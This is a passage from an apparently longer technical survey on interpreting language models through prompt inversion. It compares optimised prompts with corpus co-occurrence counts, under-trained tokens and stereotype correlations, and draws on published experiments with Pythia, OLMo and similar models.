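| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.0016 | 0.0022 | 0.00002 | the |

The identity holds in every row as long as the PMI is computed from the same smoothed counts. But each row has a different top result, so two researchers could compare the same probe with the same corpus and disagree about whether its output was unexpected.

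Yahia and colleagues smoothed differently, adding 1 to the count of the pair and 1 to the count of each word. With the adjacent counts in the example, their formula gives "scrub" a ratio of (3 + 1) / (3 + 1) and a word that never occurs a ratio of (0 + 1) / (0 + 1). Both ratios equal 1, so the two words tie at the top with a PMI of 10.0 bits. This does little harm in their study, which uses ordinary words from benchmark sentences, but in a profile covering a model's entire vocabulary, every token that never occurs would tie for first place.

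### Prompts of several tokens

Most probes use prompts of several tokens. Pair counts can still predict the result if we assume that, in text where the target comes next, the words before it occur independently of one another. This is known as the naive Bayes assumption. Bayes' rule for the whole prompt is

p(y | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(y) p(x₁, …, xₙ | y) / p(x₁, …, xₙ).

Under the assumption, p(x₁, …, xₙ | y) is the product of the separate probabilities p(xᵢ | y). Each of these equals p(xᵢ) multiplied by 2 to the power of PMI(xᵢ, y). Substituting this and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

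log₂ p(y | x₁, …, xₙ) = log₂ p(y) + Σᵢ PMI(xᵢ, y) − log₂ [p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ))].

The middle term adds up each prompt word's PMI with the target, computed from counts at that word's distance from the target. The last term measures how much more often the words of the prompt occur together than they would by chance. It does not involve the target, so it would cancel if we compared two targets after the same prompt. It doesn't cancel here because a probe compares different prompts for the same target.

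The last term is also too large to ignore. If a second word has the same counts at its own distance from "nurse" as "registered" has, the two PMIs add up to 17.3 bits. Adding log₂ p(nurse), which is −10.0, gives 7.3 bits, or a "probability" of 160. The last term has to bring this down to 1 or less. If the two words also occur independently in text where "nurse" does not follow, the probability is 0.998. The second word then adds only 1.3 bits to the log probability given by "registered" alone, although its PMI is 8.6 bits.

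So a strong associate of the target may add almost nothing to a prompt that already has another one. In the extreme case, "scrub" alone brings the probability to 1, and the remaining slots can hold any words that have occurred at those distances before "nurse". The search's choice among them is arbitrary. Even in a model made entirely of pair counts, some words in an inverted prompt would therefore be uninformative about the target.

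The result also depends on how the probe scores the target. The lead in logits that Thompson and colleagues maximised equals a difference in log probabilities. If the next-best token is y′, the lead in bits under naive Bayes is

log₂ [p(y) / p(y′)] + Σᵢ [PMI(xᵢ, y) − PMI(xᵢ, y′)].

The term for the whole prompt has disappeared, and each slot now contributes a difference between two PMIs. If the competitor of " nurse" is " doctor", a word like "hospital" may contribute little because it is associated with both. The right comparison would be a contrast between two collocation profiles, like the one between "strong" and "powerful", rather than the profile of "nurse" alone. The competitor can also change with the prompt.

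### Where a trained model departs from the identity

Experiments are needed to show how closely trained transformers follow count-based rules, but some departures are predictable, and one affects even one-token prompts. The bigram probability of "nurse" after "registered" is an average over every context in which "registered" appears, and nearly all of those contexts include earlier text. A probe, however, gives the model a text that begins with "registered". A closer match would be the share of documents beginning with "registered" that continue with "nurse", but for most words there would be very few such documents.

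**Word order.** The naive Bayes sum uses separate counts for each distance. If the counts instead come from a window that ignores position, every ordering of the same words gets the same score, but a transformer may respond very differently to "registered as a" and "as a registered".

Counts that ignore direction also include pairings in which the target comes first, and these don't train a next-token model to predict the target from the other word. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyses why models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to produce it in the other. In the simplified models it studies, training on a sequence where y follows x increases the weight from x to y but not the weight from y to x. Even after nearly perfect learning in one direction, predictions in the reverse direction were close to random guesses.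 In Church and Hanks's data, a count that ignores direction would give 109 pairings of "doctors" and "nurses" for either target. If the target is " doctors", only 10 of those pairings have "nurses" first.

**Interactions between words.** Turney gives the example of farmers who "tap" maple syrup from their trees. Without context, "knock" and "rap" seem the best synonyms for "tap", but "maple syrup" makes "drain" a better one. A sum of PMIs cannot produce this switch, because "syrup" adds the same amount to the score whichever synonym is used with it. The term for the whole prompt could even lower the score for "drain" if "drain" and "syrup" often occur together.

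Counting three words at once does capture the interaction. When Turney added one context word to the counts, the number of correct answers on a second test rose from 33 to 37 out of 50. Both the gain and the test are small, and Turney notes that each extra context word leaves fewer examples to count, possibly none.

**Unseen contexts.** Prompts as long as those that probes use are almost all missing from the corpus, so their continuations can't be counted. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion different ten-token sequences, while GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷. Almost every prompt that a search tries is therefore new to the model, and the model must extrapolate. The extrapolation may follow a real regularity in the text, as when Pereira's small model preferred Chomsky's sentence to its reverse, but it need not do so for a string of unrelated tokens.

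There is some evidence that models handle such strings differently from ordinary text. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tested two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. They compared human-written prompts with five-token prompts found by AutoPrompt. The smaller model answered more accurately with the AutoPrompt prompts (43.4% against 29.5%), although their perplexity was almost 70 times as high.

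Kervadec and colleagues also measured how much different prompts activated the same internal units, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. Human prompts with similar embeddings tended to give the same answers, with a correlation of 0.53 in the smaller model. The correlation was only 0.11 when a human prompt was paired with an AutoPrompt prompt.

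This makes it risky to predict a model's response to a garbled prompt from counts of ordinary text. But each of these prompts had to work for many facts at once, which differs from raising the probability of one token. Both models are also very small by current standards, and the overlap between types tended to be higher in the larger one.

A PMI score from a wide window does not measure the probability of the next word. Church and Hanks cite a news sentence about workers "prohibited from saving books from" a heap of ruins. "Prohibited" occurs once, but "from" occurs twice in the window after it, so dividing the pair count by the count of "prohibited" gives 2, which is too large to be a probability. They suggest dividing the pair counts by 4, the number of following positions in the window, which lowers every score by 2 bits.

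By the same reasoning, Yahia and colleagues' window of 40 words on either side could raise a score by up to 6.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 80. Most of this increase should cancel in their study, because they subtract one PMI from another for the same subject. It would not cancel in a comparison of the raw scores with PMI from adjacent words.

Even a corrected collocation score doesn't measure the same thing as inversion. "Hospital" may make it much more likely that "nurse" appears somewhere in the next 40 words, but barely change the probability that "nurse" is the very next word. A transformer can use both kinds of evidence, taking the topic from early in the prompt and the grammar from its last few tokens. The last token comes right before the target, so it is best compared with counts of adjacent words, while earlier tokens need counts from wider windows. A researcher who checks an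 inverted prompt against only one of these types of count could easily mistake an ordinary collocation for something the model learned beyond the counts.

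## What are inverted prompts made of?

Researchers have compared the last token of inverted prompts with counts of adjacent words, and the results are much like those for ordinary text. Nobody appears to have compared the earlier tokens with counts from wider windows. Most of what is known about those tokens comes from experiments that delete, replace or reorder them.

Rakotonirina and colleagues did the most detailed experiments of this kind. They took passages from Wikipedia, had the open model Pythia-6.9B continue each one, and searched for ten-token prompts that made it produce the same continuation. They left out continuations that closely resembled the Wikipedia text, since the model might have memorised those. Pythia suits this work because its training text, the Pile, is public, so anyone can count the words in it.

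One of the inverted prompts consists of three end-of-text markers and the words "European devastated 1941 prompted". Pythia continues it with "the United States to enter the war." The prompt isn't grammatical, but it might work because "prompted" leads naturally to "the" and the other words suggest the Second World War.

### Deleting and replacing tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested which tokens mattered by deleting tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73.2% of the 208 prompts, which lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but 24.1% of the remaining ones. Some tokens in an inverted prompt may therefore be padding unrelated to the target.

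The amount of padding varies between models. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 86% of the prompts for Pythia-12B and 60% of those for OLMo-7B, another open model, but only 27% of those for the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B. The last figure is rough because they had only 104 prompts for that version.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. On average, a token had 303 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but half of the tokens had 15 or fewer. They call tokens with many such substitutes "fillers" and tokens with few "key tokens". The last token and the tokens they could delete are the other two of the four kinds.

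| Kind of token | Effect of changing it | Example | Comparison with corpus counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Almost any replacement ruins the continuation | "prompted", before "the" | Adjacent pairs counted in the Pile |
| Key token | Only a few replacements work, often related words | "Tehran", replaceable by "Iran" | No wide-window counts |
| Filler | Many unrelated replacements work, but deletion does not | Digits, parts of names | No wide-window counts |
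| Deletable token | Deletion leaves the continuation unchanged | Brackets, "on", "for" | None needed |

Fillers may still carry some information. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that digits are interchangeable where the model requires a number but not a particular one, as are "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith" where it requires a surname. If so, a filler represents a class of words, and the choice of word within that class is arbitrary. An auditor who found "Smith" in an inverted prompt would then be wrong to conclude that the model associates the target with people called Smith.

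The idea of fillers is compatible with an earlier experiment that seems to contradict it. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) expected many of the strange tokens in optimised prompts to be replaceable. But when they swapped individual tokens for a placeholder that stands for an unknown word, the output generally changed more for optimised prompts than for natural ones. Even 303 substitutes are only 3% of the 10,000 that Rakotonirina and colleagues tried, so a single arbitrary replacement for a filler would usually fail.

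People can partly recognise the important tokens. Rakotonirina and three co-authors labelled tokens as important or unimportant after seeing both the prompt and its continuation. The tokens they considered important had a median of only two substitutes. However, in a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed on just 63.3%. An auditor without deletion and replacement tests is likely to do worse.

The same tests gave similar results on the original Wikipedia passages. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten more than 99.5% of them, removing 61% of the tokens on average, and the last token again mattered most. Natural prompts also contained both fillers and key tokens. So these features of inverted prompts mostly reflect how the models respond to text in general.

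### The last token

Rakotonirina and colleagues looked up the frequency of adjacent token pairs in the Pile. Most of the pairs inside the inverted prompts never occur there. By contrast, the boundary bigrams, each made of the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation, had nearly the same frequency distribution as pairs in natural text. Typical boundary bigrams are "decides to", "compatible with" and "coincide with".

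This comparison is the closest anyone has come to checking inverted prompts against a collocation profile, and the prompts look like ordinary collocation at this position. But it used raw frequencies instead of PMI, so it does not show whether the last token is specifically associated with what follows. The result also describes the prompts as a group, so some individual boundary bigrams could still be rare.

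The targets also differ from those of an inversion probe. An eight-token continuation often starts with a function word like "to" or "with", which many words can naturally precede. The prompt's last token only has to start the phrase correctly, while the rest of the prompt has to supply its subject. If the target is the single token " nurse", the boundary bigram includes the entire target, so the last token may well matter even more.

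Two of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for "dog" are consistent with this, since changing only the last word, from "a" to "your", made "dog" the most likely next token. "Your dog" is a common phrase, so counting adjacent words would probably have found "your" without any search. Its appearance in the prompts is therefore weak evidence of what the model associates with dogs.

### Key tokens

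Key tokens are the most promising place to look for associations that adjacent pairs don't capture. Their substitutes tend to have similar meanings, though the similarity is often loose. "Irish" can replace "Ireland", but "then" can also replace "before", and "leaving" can replace "forming".

Rakotonirina and colleagues measured this similarity with FastText, which represents words as vectors. FastText learns its vectors mainly from the words that surround each word in a corpus, so this similarity is a second-order association that still comes from the corpus. The measure also compares a key token with its substitutes, not with the target.

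Some replacements do show a connection between key tokens and the output. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt, "Arizona" changed to "Canada" in the continuation "making it the largest city in Arizona". In 59% of all the cases where a replacement changed a single word of the continuation, the replacement token was more similar to the new word than to the old one. The original token was more similar to the new word in 48% of them. The difference is in the expected direction but fairly small, and these cases made up only about 3% of the total.

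One would expect Phoenix to appear near Arizona in a large corpus, and Toronto near Canada. One would also expect "autoimmune" and "antibodies" to appear near "attack the body's own tissues," the continuation of a prompt that contains both words and ends in "they." Counting co-occurrences within a 40-word window might find all of these links or only some, and any it missed could reflect a regularity wider than co-occurrence. Because the Pile is public, a researcher could settle this by calculating the PMI between each key token and the words of the continuation.

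A collocation profile that ignores word order would be incomplete. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled each prompt's tokens and compared the new continuation with the original using BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts that is 1 for identical texts. The average was 0.03 when they shuffled all the tokens and 0.06 when they kept the last one in place, so the order of the earlier tokens matters too. Some of this order resembles ordinary text. Of the pairs inside prompts that occur in the Pile in at least one order, 60.5% were in the order that is more frequent there.

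### Prompts made of whole words

Inverted prompts are hard to read partly because they contain so many word fragments. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, avoided this problem by training a small model with a vocabulary of whole words on TinyStories, machine-written stories simple enough for a three-year-old. They also studied 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They optimized prompts to match the entire output distributions of natural prompts.

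They measured a token's influence by removing it and calculating how far the model's output changed:

influence of token i = KL(outputs after the full prompt ‖ outputs after the prompt without token i)

One natural prompt was "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." The inverted prompt for it ends with an exclamation mark, which had the most influence (14.04), followed by the names "Timothy" (2.55) and "Pete" (0.70). It also includes "beamed", which could be read as an association with "proudly", and "display", "colours" and "page", which could be read as associations with the printed picture. These four words all had less influence than "Pete".

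Those words may still have been useful, because a strong associate can add very little to a prompt that already contains another one, as the naive Bayes calculation showed. Removing "display" might have little effect while "colours" and "page" remain, even if removing all three might have a large effect. Melamed and colleagues removed only one token at a time, so their scores cannot distinguish redundant words from irrelevant ones.

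Punctuation was the largest category among the most influential tokens in the models without instruction tuning, while nouns were the largest category everywhere else. The pattern was similar in natural prompts. Punctuation probably scores highly because it usually comes last and determines whether the model starts a new sentence. In a prompt for a web-address request, the most influential token was a cluster of punctuation at 3.68, followed by "URL" at 2.65. This is close to the pattern Rakotonirina and colleagues found, in which the last token fixes the form of the continuation and a key token relates to its subject.

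### Separate pathways?

Kervadec and colleagues (2023) argued that language models process machine-generated prompts differently from human ones, citing the low overlap in activated units described earlier. They also identified units typical of each type of prompt and recorded which vocabulary items activated them most. In the smaller OPT model, the units typical of human prompts responded to words like "what" and "does", and those typical of AutoPrompt prompts responded to programming terms like "iterator" and "handler". However, only four units in each model met their criteria for AutoPrompt prompts, and in the larger model those four responded to many more ordinary words.

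Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences affect the model's output. A simple classifier could tell inverted prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using only a few of the numbers that represent the last token inside the model. Melamed and colleagues then set the most distinctive of these numbers to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. In most layers, this changed the predictions for inverted prompts about as much as for natural ones. The experiment found no separate mechanism that inverted prompts depend on.

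In the instruction-tuned models, the two prompts in a pair had similar representations in the early layers, diverged in the middle and became similar again in the last few layers. The late similarity is not surprising, because the search selected prompts that produce the same output.

None of this shows that an inverted prompt expresses an association from outside the corpus. A string of rare, disconnected words would probably produce unusual activations even if each word's effect on the target matched its co-occurrence counts. Familiar activations would not show that the association came from the corpus, either.

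Prompts of the kind Kervadec and colleagues studied need a trained model to work. When they ran AutoPrompt on three untrained versions of the larger OPT model, the prompts' accuracy was 0% in nearly all cases. But answering many factual questions correctly is much harder than raising the probability of one token, so an inversion probe might still find a prompt that works on an untrained network.

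### A preference for rare tokens

Melamed and colleagues also compared the tokens in inverted prompts with the training text of the TinyStories model and Pythia-1.4B. For both models, tokens that were rare in training appeared more often in the inverted prompts than in the natural ones.

Tokens were also more evenly distributed in inverted prompts than in natural ones. Normalised entropy measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means every token used appears equally often. In the TinyStories model, it was 0.897 for inverted prompts and 0.710 for natural ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 0.934 and 0.799. Natural prompts score lower because they often repeat a few words, such as "the".

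Random tokens would show both of these patterns. Most items in a vocabulary are rare, so a random sample would consist mainly of rare tokens and would use them very evenly. Greedy coordinate search normally starts from arbitrary tokens, and those in unimportant slots may never change. Showing that the search favors rare tokens would require comparing its output with random draws from the vocabulary, not only with natural prompts. Separating the tokens by influence would also help. If only the least influential ones are unusually rare, we can learn almost nothing about the target from their rarity.

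### Under-trained tokens

Melamed and colleagues suggest another explanation, that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give the search a stronger signal, but they did not test this.

Under-trained tokens can arise when a model's vocabulary comes from different text than its training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several odd tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for programming, to single documents. One document, a file of solutions to a word game, contributed "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a group of Swiss German dialects. Merging also leaves fragments such as " TheNitrome", which is in GPT-2's vocabulary along with the full username " TheNitromeFan".

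Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens by examining the models' embeddings. In many models, if a token never occurs in the training data, its input vector either stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. They prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. In most models, this confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained.

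| Model | Vocabulary built from | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Text chosen for GPT-2 | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | The same vocabulary, but a different training text | 200 / 999 |
| Pythia 6.7B | The Pile, also its training text | 14 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | The Pile, but a different training text | 178 / 993 |

A token can be under-trained in one model and not in another. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Rumbelow and Watkins named their post after, passed Land and Bartolo's test for under-training in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both models use the same vocabulary. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the 141 strange tokens Rumbelow and Watkins listed never occur in a sample of 9 billion tokens of web text.

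New models can still have this problem. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters. A large group of its 131,072 vocabulary items turned out not to occur in the corpus. Many were for tab indentation and Windows line endings, and the developers added code containing them before training.

An inversion search selects tokens by their effect on the output, whatever the reason for that effect, so it might choose an under-trained token. The effect of any one such token is largely accidental, but the vocabulary contains many of them, and one may happen to make the target more likely.

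How often GCG picks under-trained tokens probably depends on the model. GCG scores each candidate by multiplying its input vector by the gradient, so a token with a very short vector gets a middling score and should rarely reach the shortlist. Under-trained tokens are therefore unlikely choices in models such as Pythia, where their input vectors are short. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, and *Measuring Affinity* reports that many of the tokens with long output vectors are rare or under-trained, so GPT-2's shortlist may favour them.

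### Missing prior or under-training?

The other explanation for the rare tokens is that a bare search leaves out the prior, p(x). Which explanation is right matters for a probe, because a rare word like "scrub" can have a real association with "nurse" that anyone can find by counting co-occurrences in a corpus, while an under-trained token has no such connection to the target.

*BayesPrompt* argues that optimised prompts are unreadable because the objective lacks a prior over prompts. Its experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, finetuned on factual questions, and searched for questions that would produce 371 given answers. GCG produced gibberish from a random start, as expected, but it still did so after the researchers added the log prior, log p(x), to the objective. One result, for the answer "Federer", was "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". The prompts became much more fluent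 when the search used the same objective but started from a question written by a model trained on reversed text.

So the objective is only part of the explanation. A search that changes one token at a time may be unable to get from random tokens to a sentence, even if the sentence would score better. Some rare tokens may then remain because the search got stuck.

Adding a prior also cannot distinguish the two explanations, because under-trained tokens are improbable in almost any context, so a fluency penalty discourages them along with rare but well-trained words. A better test is to remove under-trained tokens from the allowed vocabulary and leave everything else unchanged. If under-trained tokens were responsible, the search should find weaker prompts with fewer rare tokens. If the missing prior was responsible, little should change.

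Melamed and colleagues ran a cruder version of this test in 2023. They removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama 2, keeping only those that occurred in an English corpus. The resulting prompts matched the originals about as well as before and contained fewer special characters. The strange tokens were therefore unnecessary, even though the search tended to use them when they were available.

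Under-training is unlikely to explain the odd tokens in Vicuna's prompts. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Many of the odd tokens are fragments of Russian and other languages, which are rare in English text but may be well trained.

The evidence from Pythia also favours the missing prior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports exact counts for Pythia's training corpus of about 300 billion tokens, in which 50,063 of the 50,277 vocabulary items occur at least once. The 214 that never occur are 0.4% of the vocabulary, too few to explain a general shift towards rare tokens. Rare tokens also need not be untrained, since a token that occurs once in every 10 million positions would still appear about 30,000 times in such a corpus.

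The TinyStories model is harder to judge. Melamed and colleagues built its vocabulary from its own training text, so every word should occur there at least once. But 46,137 words is a very large vocabulary for stories aimed at three-year-olds, and many of them may have occurred only a few times. Under-training could therefore explain more of the preference here.

Comparing Pythia and OLMo would be a more direct test. Their vocabularies are nearly identical, but Land and Bartolo confirmed over twelve times as many under-trained tokens in OLMo v1.7 as in Pythia. If under-training causes the preference for rare tokens, the same search on the same targets should return noticeably more under-trained tokens in OLMo, and removing them should weaken OLMo's prompts more than Pythia's. If the missing prior is the main cause, rare tokens should be about equally common in both models' prompts, and most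 of them should have appeared thousands of times in each model's training data.

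## Do models hold associations that counts do not predict?

An inversion probe can reveal something beyond corpus counts only if the model holds an association that the counts do not predict. The residual association is the part of a model's association that co-occurrence counts and word frequencies cannot explain. Several studies have compared language models with counts from text similar to their training data, which gives some idea of how large this residual is. They all worked forwards, giving a model some text and measuring its predictions or internal activity, and none used inversion.

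### Predicting the next token from short sequences

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared a small transformer's predictions with counts of short token sequences. The transformer had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, the simple stories that Melamed and colleagues also used. A standard n-gram model predicts the token that most often followed the last few tokens in the corpus. Nguyen used a broader family of rules, which can keep each of the last seven tokens, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "Roxy loved to" in one story, the transformer's top prediction was "play". A rule that searches the corpus for a full stop, any one token and then "loved to" also predicted "play".

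The table shows how often the top predictions matched, over about 22,000 tokens from stories outside the training data.

| Prediction from counts | With one token of context | With up to seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest recent sequence that occurs in the corpus | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken sequence | 30.0% | 65.6% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 30.0% | 71.1% |
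| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 30.0% | 78.0% |

With a different measure of closeness, the last figure rises to 79%. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the best rules matched 68% of top predictions.

Only the first row contains real predictions. For the others, Nguyen picked the rule that came closest to the transformer's output after seeing that output. The largest set has several hundred rules, so some of the matches must be coincidences. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because we can't tell in advance which rule the transformer will follow. The fairer estimate of what counts can predict is therefore 56.7%, although Nguyen left out more sophisticated n-gram models that might have done better.

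The 30.0% in the first column is based on counts of adjacent pairs, so even a small model of children's stories differs from these counts in most of its top predictions. Much of the difference disappears when the counts cover longer sequences, so that part reflects patterns in the text that extend beyond adjacent pairs.

Nguyen also trained five models on the same stories in different orders and compared their predictions after about 6,000 seven-token sequences. Where the models closely agreed, some rule based on an unbroken sequence was usually close to their shared prediction, even if the full sequence was rare in the corpus. The predictions furthest from every rule were therefore mostly those on which the models disagreed. In this small setting, much of what the counts failed to describe was specific to one training run, and Nguyen suggests treating it as noise.

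Counts over short contexts also predict the transformer's output less accurately later in training. Its predictions first moved towards rules with up to four tokens of context and later moved away from them, while continuing to move towards rules with six or seven. A comparison with pair counts alone would therefore show a growing residual even if the model were only learning to use more of the same text.

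These results may not carry over directly to inversion. A top prediction is often a common word, but an audit might probe a noun that is rarely the most likely next token. Counts could match most top predictions without showing which contexts raise the probability of " nurse" from very low to low.

### Facts and dates

Average co-occurrence is a good guide to how a model represents a factual relation. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from the model's internal representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, to that of the object, such as the trumpet. They then used the map to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead.

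The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects occurred in the same training sequence, but at only 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects and 0.59 with that of the objects. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in the training data of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. How early in training the model reached this number made little difference.

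A correlation of 0.82 means the counts account for about two-thirds of the variation. But each data point is an average over a whole relation, so the correlation does not show how well counts predict a single pair like Miles Davis and the trumpet.

For single pairs, the connection looks much weaker. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often a subject and object had co-occurred from the log probability the model gave the correct answer and its accuracy over several trials. When they fitted the method on OLMo-7B and tested it on GPT-J, 66% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 57% for always guessing the average count. When they fitted it on GPT-J and tested it on OLMo-7B, it achieved 60%, which was worse than the 67% for guessing the average. The average is hard to beat because most of the counts are close to it. Still, an inversion probe relies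 on the same output probabilities, and they contained little information about how often two particular names had appeared together.

The relation between stars and their constellations looks like a clear exception to the influence of counts. Given five solved examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars, although a star and its constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. This could be a residual association, but there are simpler possible explanations. The solved examples show that the answer is a constellation, which leaves far fewer candidates. The counts may also be too low, since an exact search for "Boötes" would miss any text that spells it "Bootes".

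Merullo and colleagues did not test stereotypes. They note that language models associate pilots with men, but that "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". This makes it harder to decide which co-occurrences to count.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower association, between years and verb tenses, in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models the prompt "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models (models without post-training), it differed from the year the training data ended by 0.85 years on average.

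OLMo 2 was pre-trained in two stages on different text, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check whether the implied year changed with the training data. For each stage, they counted uses of the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and separately counted all sentences that contained both a year and one of the verb tenses.

| Source of the implied current year | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
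|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within sentences | 2017 | 2023 |

Both models moved in the same direction as the counts. The counts also matched each year's tense probabilities better than a baseline that used only how common each tense was. Cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, improved by 0.12 for the exact-phrase counts and 0.33 for the sentence counts.

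The first stage also shows how easily the choice of count can create an apparent residual. With sentence counts alone, the models appear to be four or five years ahead of their corpus. Counts of the exact phrase reduce this gap to one or two years.

The association seems to depend on the year itself appearing in the prompt. When van Adrichem and colleagues named an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for events that took place after their training data ended. The models showed no sign of combining the event's date with the link between years and tenses, which would have been a good example of an association beyond pair counts.

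Counts were worse at predicting the year that a base model states outright. Given prompts such as "Write a story about the current year. Story: The year is", the 7B model answered 2016 on average after each training stage. The most frequent year in the training text, counted in phrases of the form "In [year]", was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. But the model gave its chosen year an average probability of only 5% to 6%, so there was hardly an association to explain. Counts of the years that follow "The year is" would also have matched the prompt more closely.

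After instruction tuning, both sizes of OLMo 2 gave the current year as 2023, the most frequent year in the tuning data, so counts from that data predicted their answer. The link between years and tenses was harder to change. In tests covering 351 target years, naming a different current year in the prompt changed the stated year 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by the tenses only 1.7% of the time.

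### How strongly do counts predict stereotypes?

The comparison most relevant to audits comes from Yahia and colleagues, who found that models tend to prefer the stereotyped sentence in a pair when the corpus contains the matching association. The weaker this correlation is, the more of the models' preferences it leaves unexplained.

They used a partial Spearman correlation, which compares rankings after removing the influence of other variables. The calculation has four steps:

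1. For each sentence pair, subtract the PMI between the subject and the opposite word from the PMI between the subject and the stereotyped word. Both come from counts of words within 40 words of each other.
2. Replace the PMI differences, the model's preferences and four control variables with their ranks across all the pairs. The controls are the frequency of the words that the two sentences share, the sum and the difference of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in length.
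3. Use linear regression to predict the ranks of the PMI differences from the ranks of the controls, and subtract the predictions from the actual ranks. Do the same for the model's preferences.
4. Calculate the ordinary correlation between the two sets of leftovers.

In symbols, if e_PMI and e_model are the leftovers,

ρ = Σᵢ e_PMI,ᵢ e_model,ᵢ / √(Σᵢ e_PMI,ᵢ² × Σᵢ e_model,ᵢ²).

A positive ρ means that stronger stereotypes in the corpus tend to go with stereotyped preferences in the model, beyond what frequency and length would predict. Without controls for frequency and length, a model that preferred "lazy" to "diligent" only because "lazy" was more common could seem to have learned something about Italians.

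Yahia and colleagues took their counts from samples of each model's own pre-training corpus, with about 21 billion tokens sampled for Pythia. The significant correlation that appeared early in training held on both benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training. When they analysed each type of stereotype separately, the correlation was positive for most of them, so no single type was responsible for the overall result.

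They plot ρ but do not report its numerical value. The correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 elsewhere in their paper are between a model's overall stereotype score and its general language ability at different points in training, so they are not values of ρ.

A statistically significant ρ can still be very small. With the 1,677 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, a correlation of about 0.05 would be significant at the 5% level but would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in the ranks. The true ρ could be much higher, so we can't tell from significance alone whether counts predict most of the models' stereotypes or almost none of them.

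Even a small ρ would not establish that models hold large associations beyond what the counts predict, because noise in the measurements also lowers the correlation. The benchmark score records only which sentence the model prefers, so a slight preference scores the same as a strong one. The PMI values come from samples of the corpora, and a 40-word window may be too wide for some associations and too narrow for others. The variation that the counts leave unexplained is therefore a mixture of measurement error, wider regularities in the text and training effects.

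### Do the same stereotypes return under another seed?

Retraining the model with different random seeds can help explain a preference that the counts do not predict. If the preference returns under every seed, the counts probably missed something in the text, or the architecture and training procedure favour it. If it disappears, it came from randomness in the original training run.

The physical-appearance scores that varied so much across the ten seeds come from only 72 sentence pairs. The lowest score was 45.83% and the highest was 65.28%, a difference of 14 pairs. If each seed redrew all 72 preferences at random, with a 57% chance of preferring the stereotyped sentence to match the actual average, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. The actual standard deviation was 5.9, so the scores were no more stable than random redraws would be.

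Gender stereotypes were more stable. With 320 pairs, random redraws would produce a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, but the observed value was 1.3, which suggests that many of the same gender preferences returned under different seeds. Ten models is a small sample for this estimate, and the totals do not show which pairs changed. Still, an auditor who finds an unexpected association with physical appearance in one of these models has good reason to check another seed before looking for an explanation in the corpus.

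Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models of about a billion parameters each, trained on different data. Five were trained on different proportions of two web-based collections, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7.

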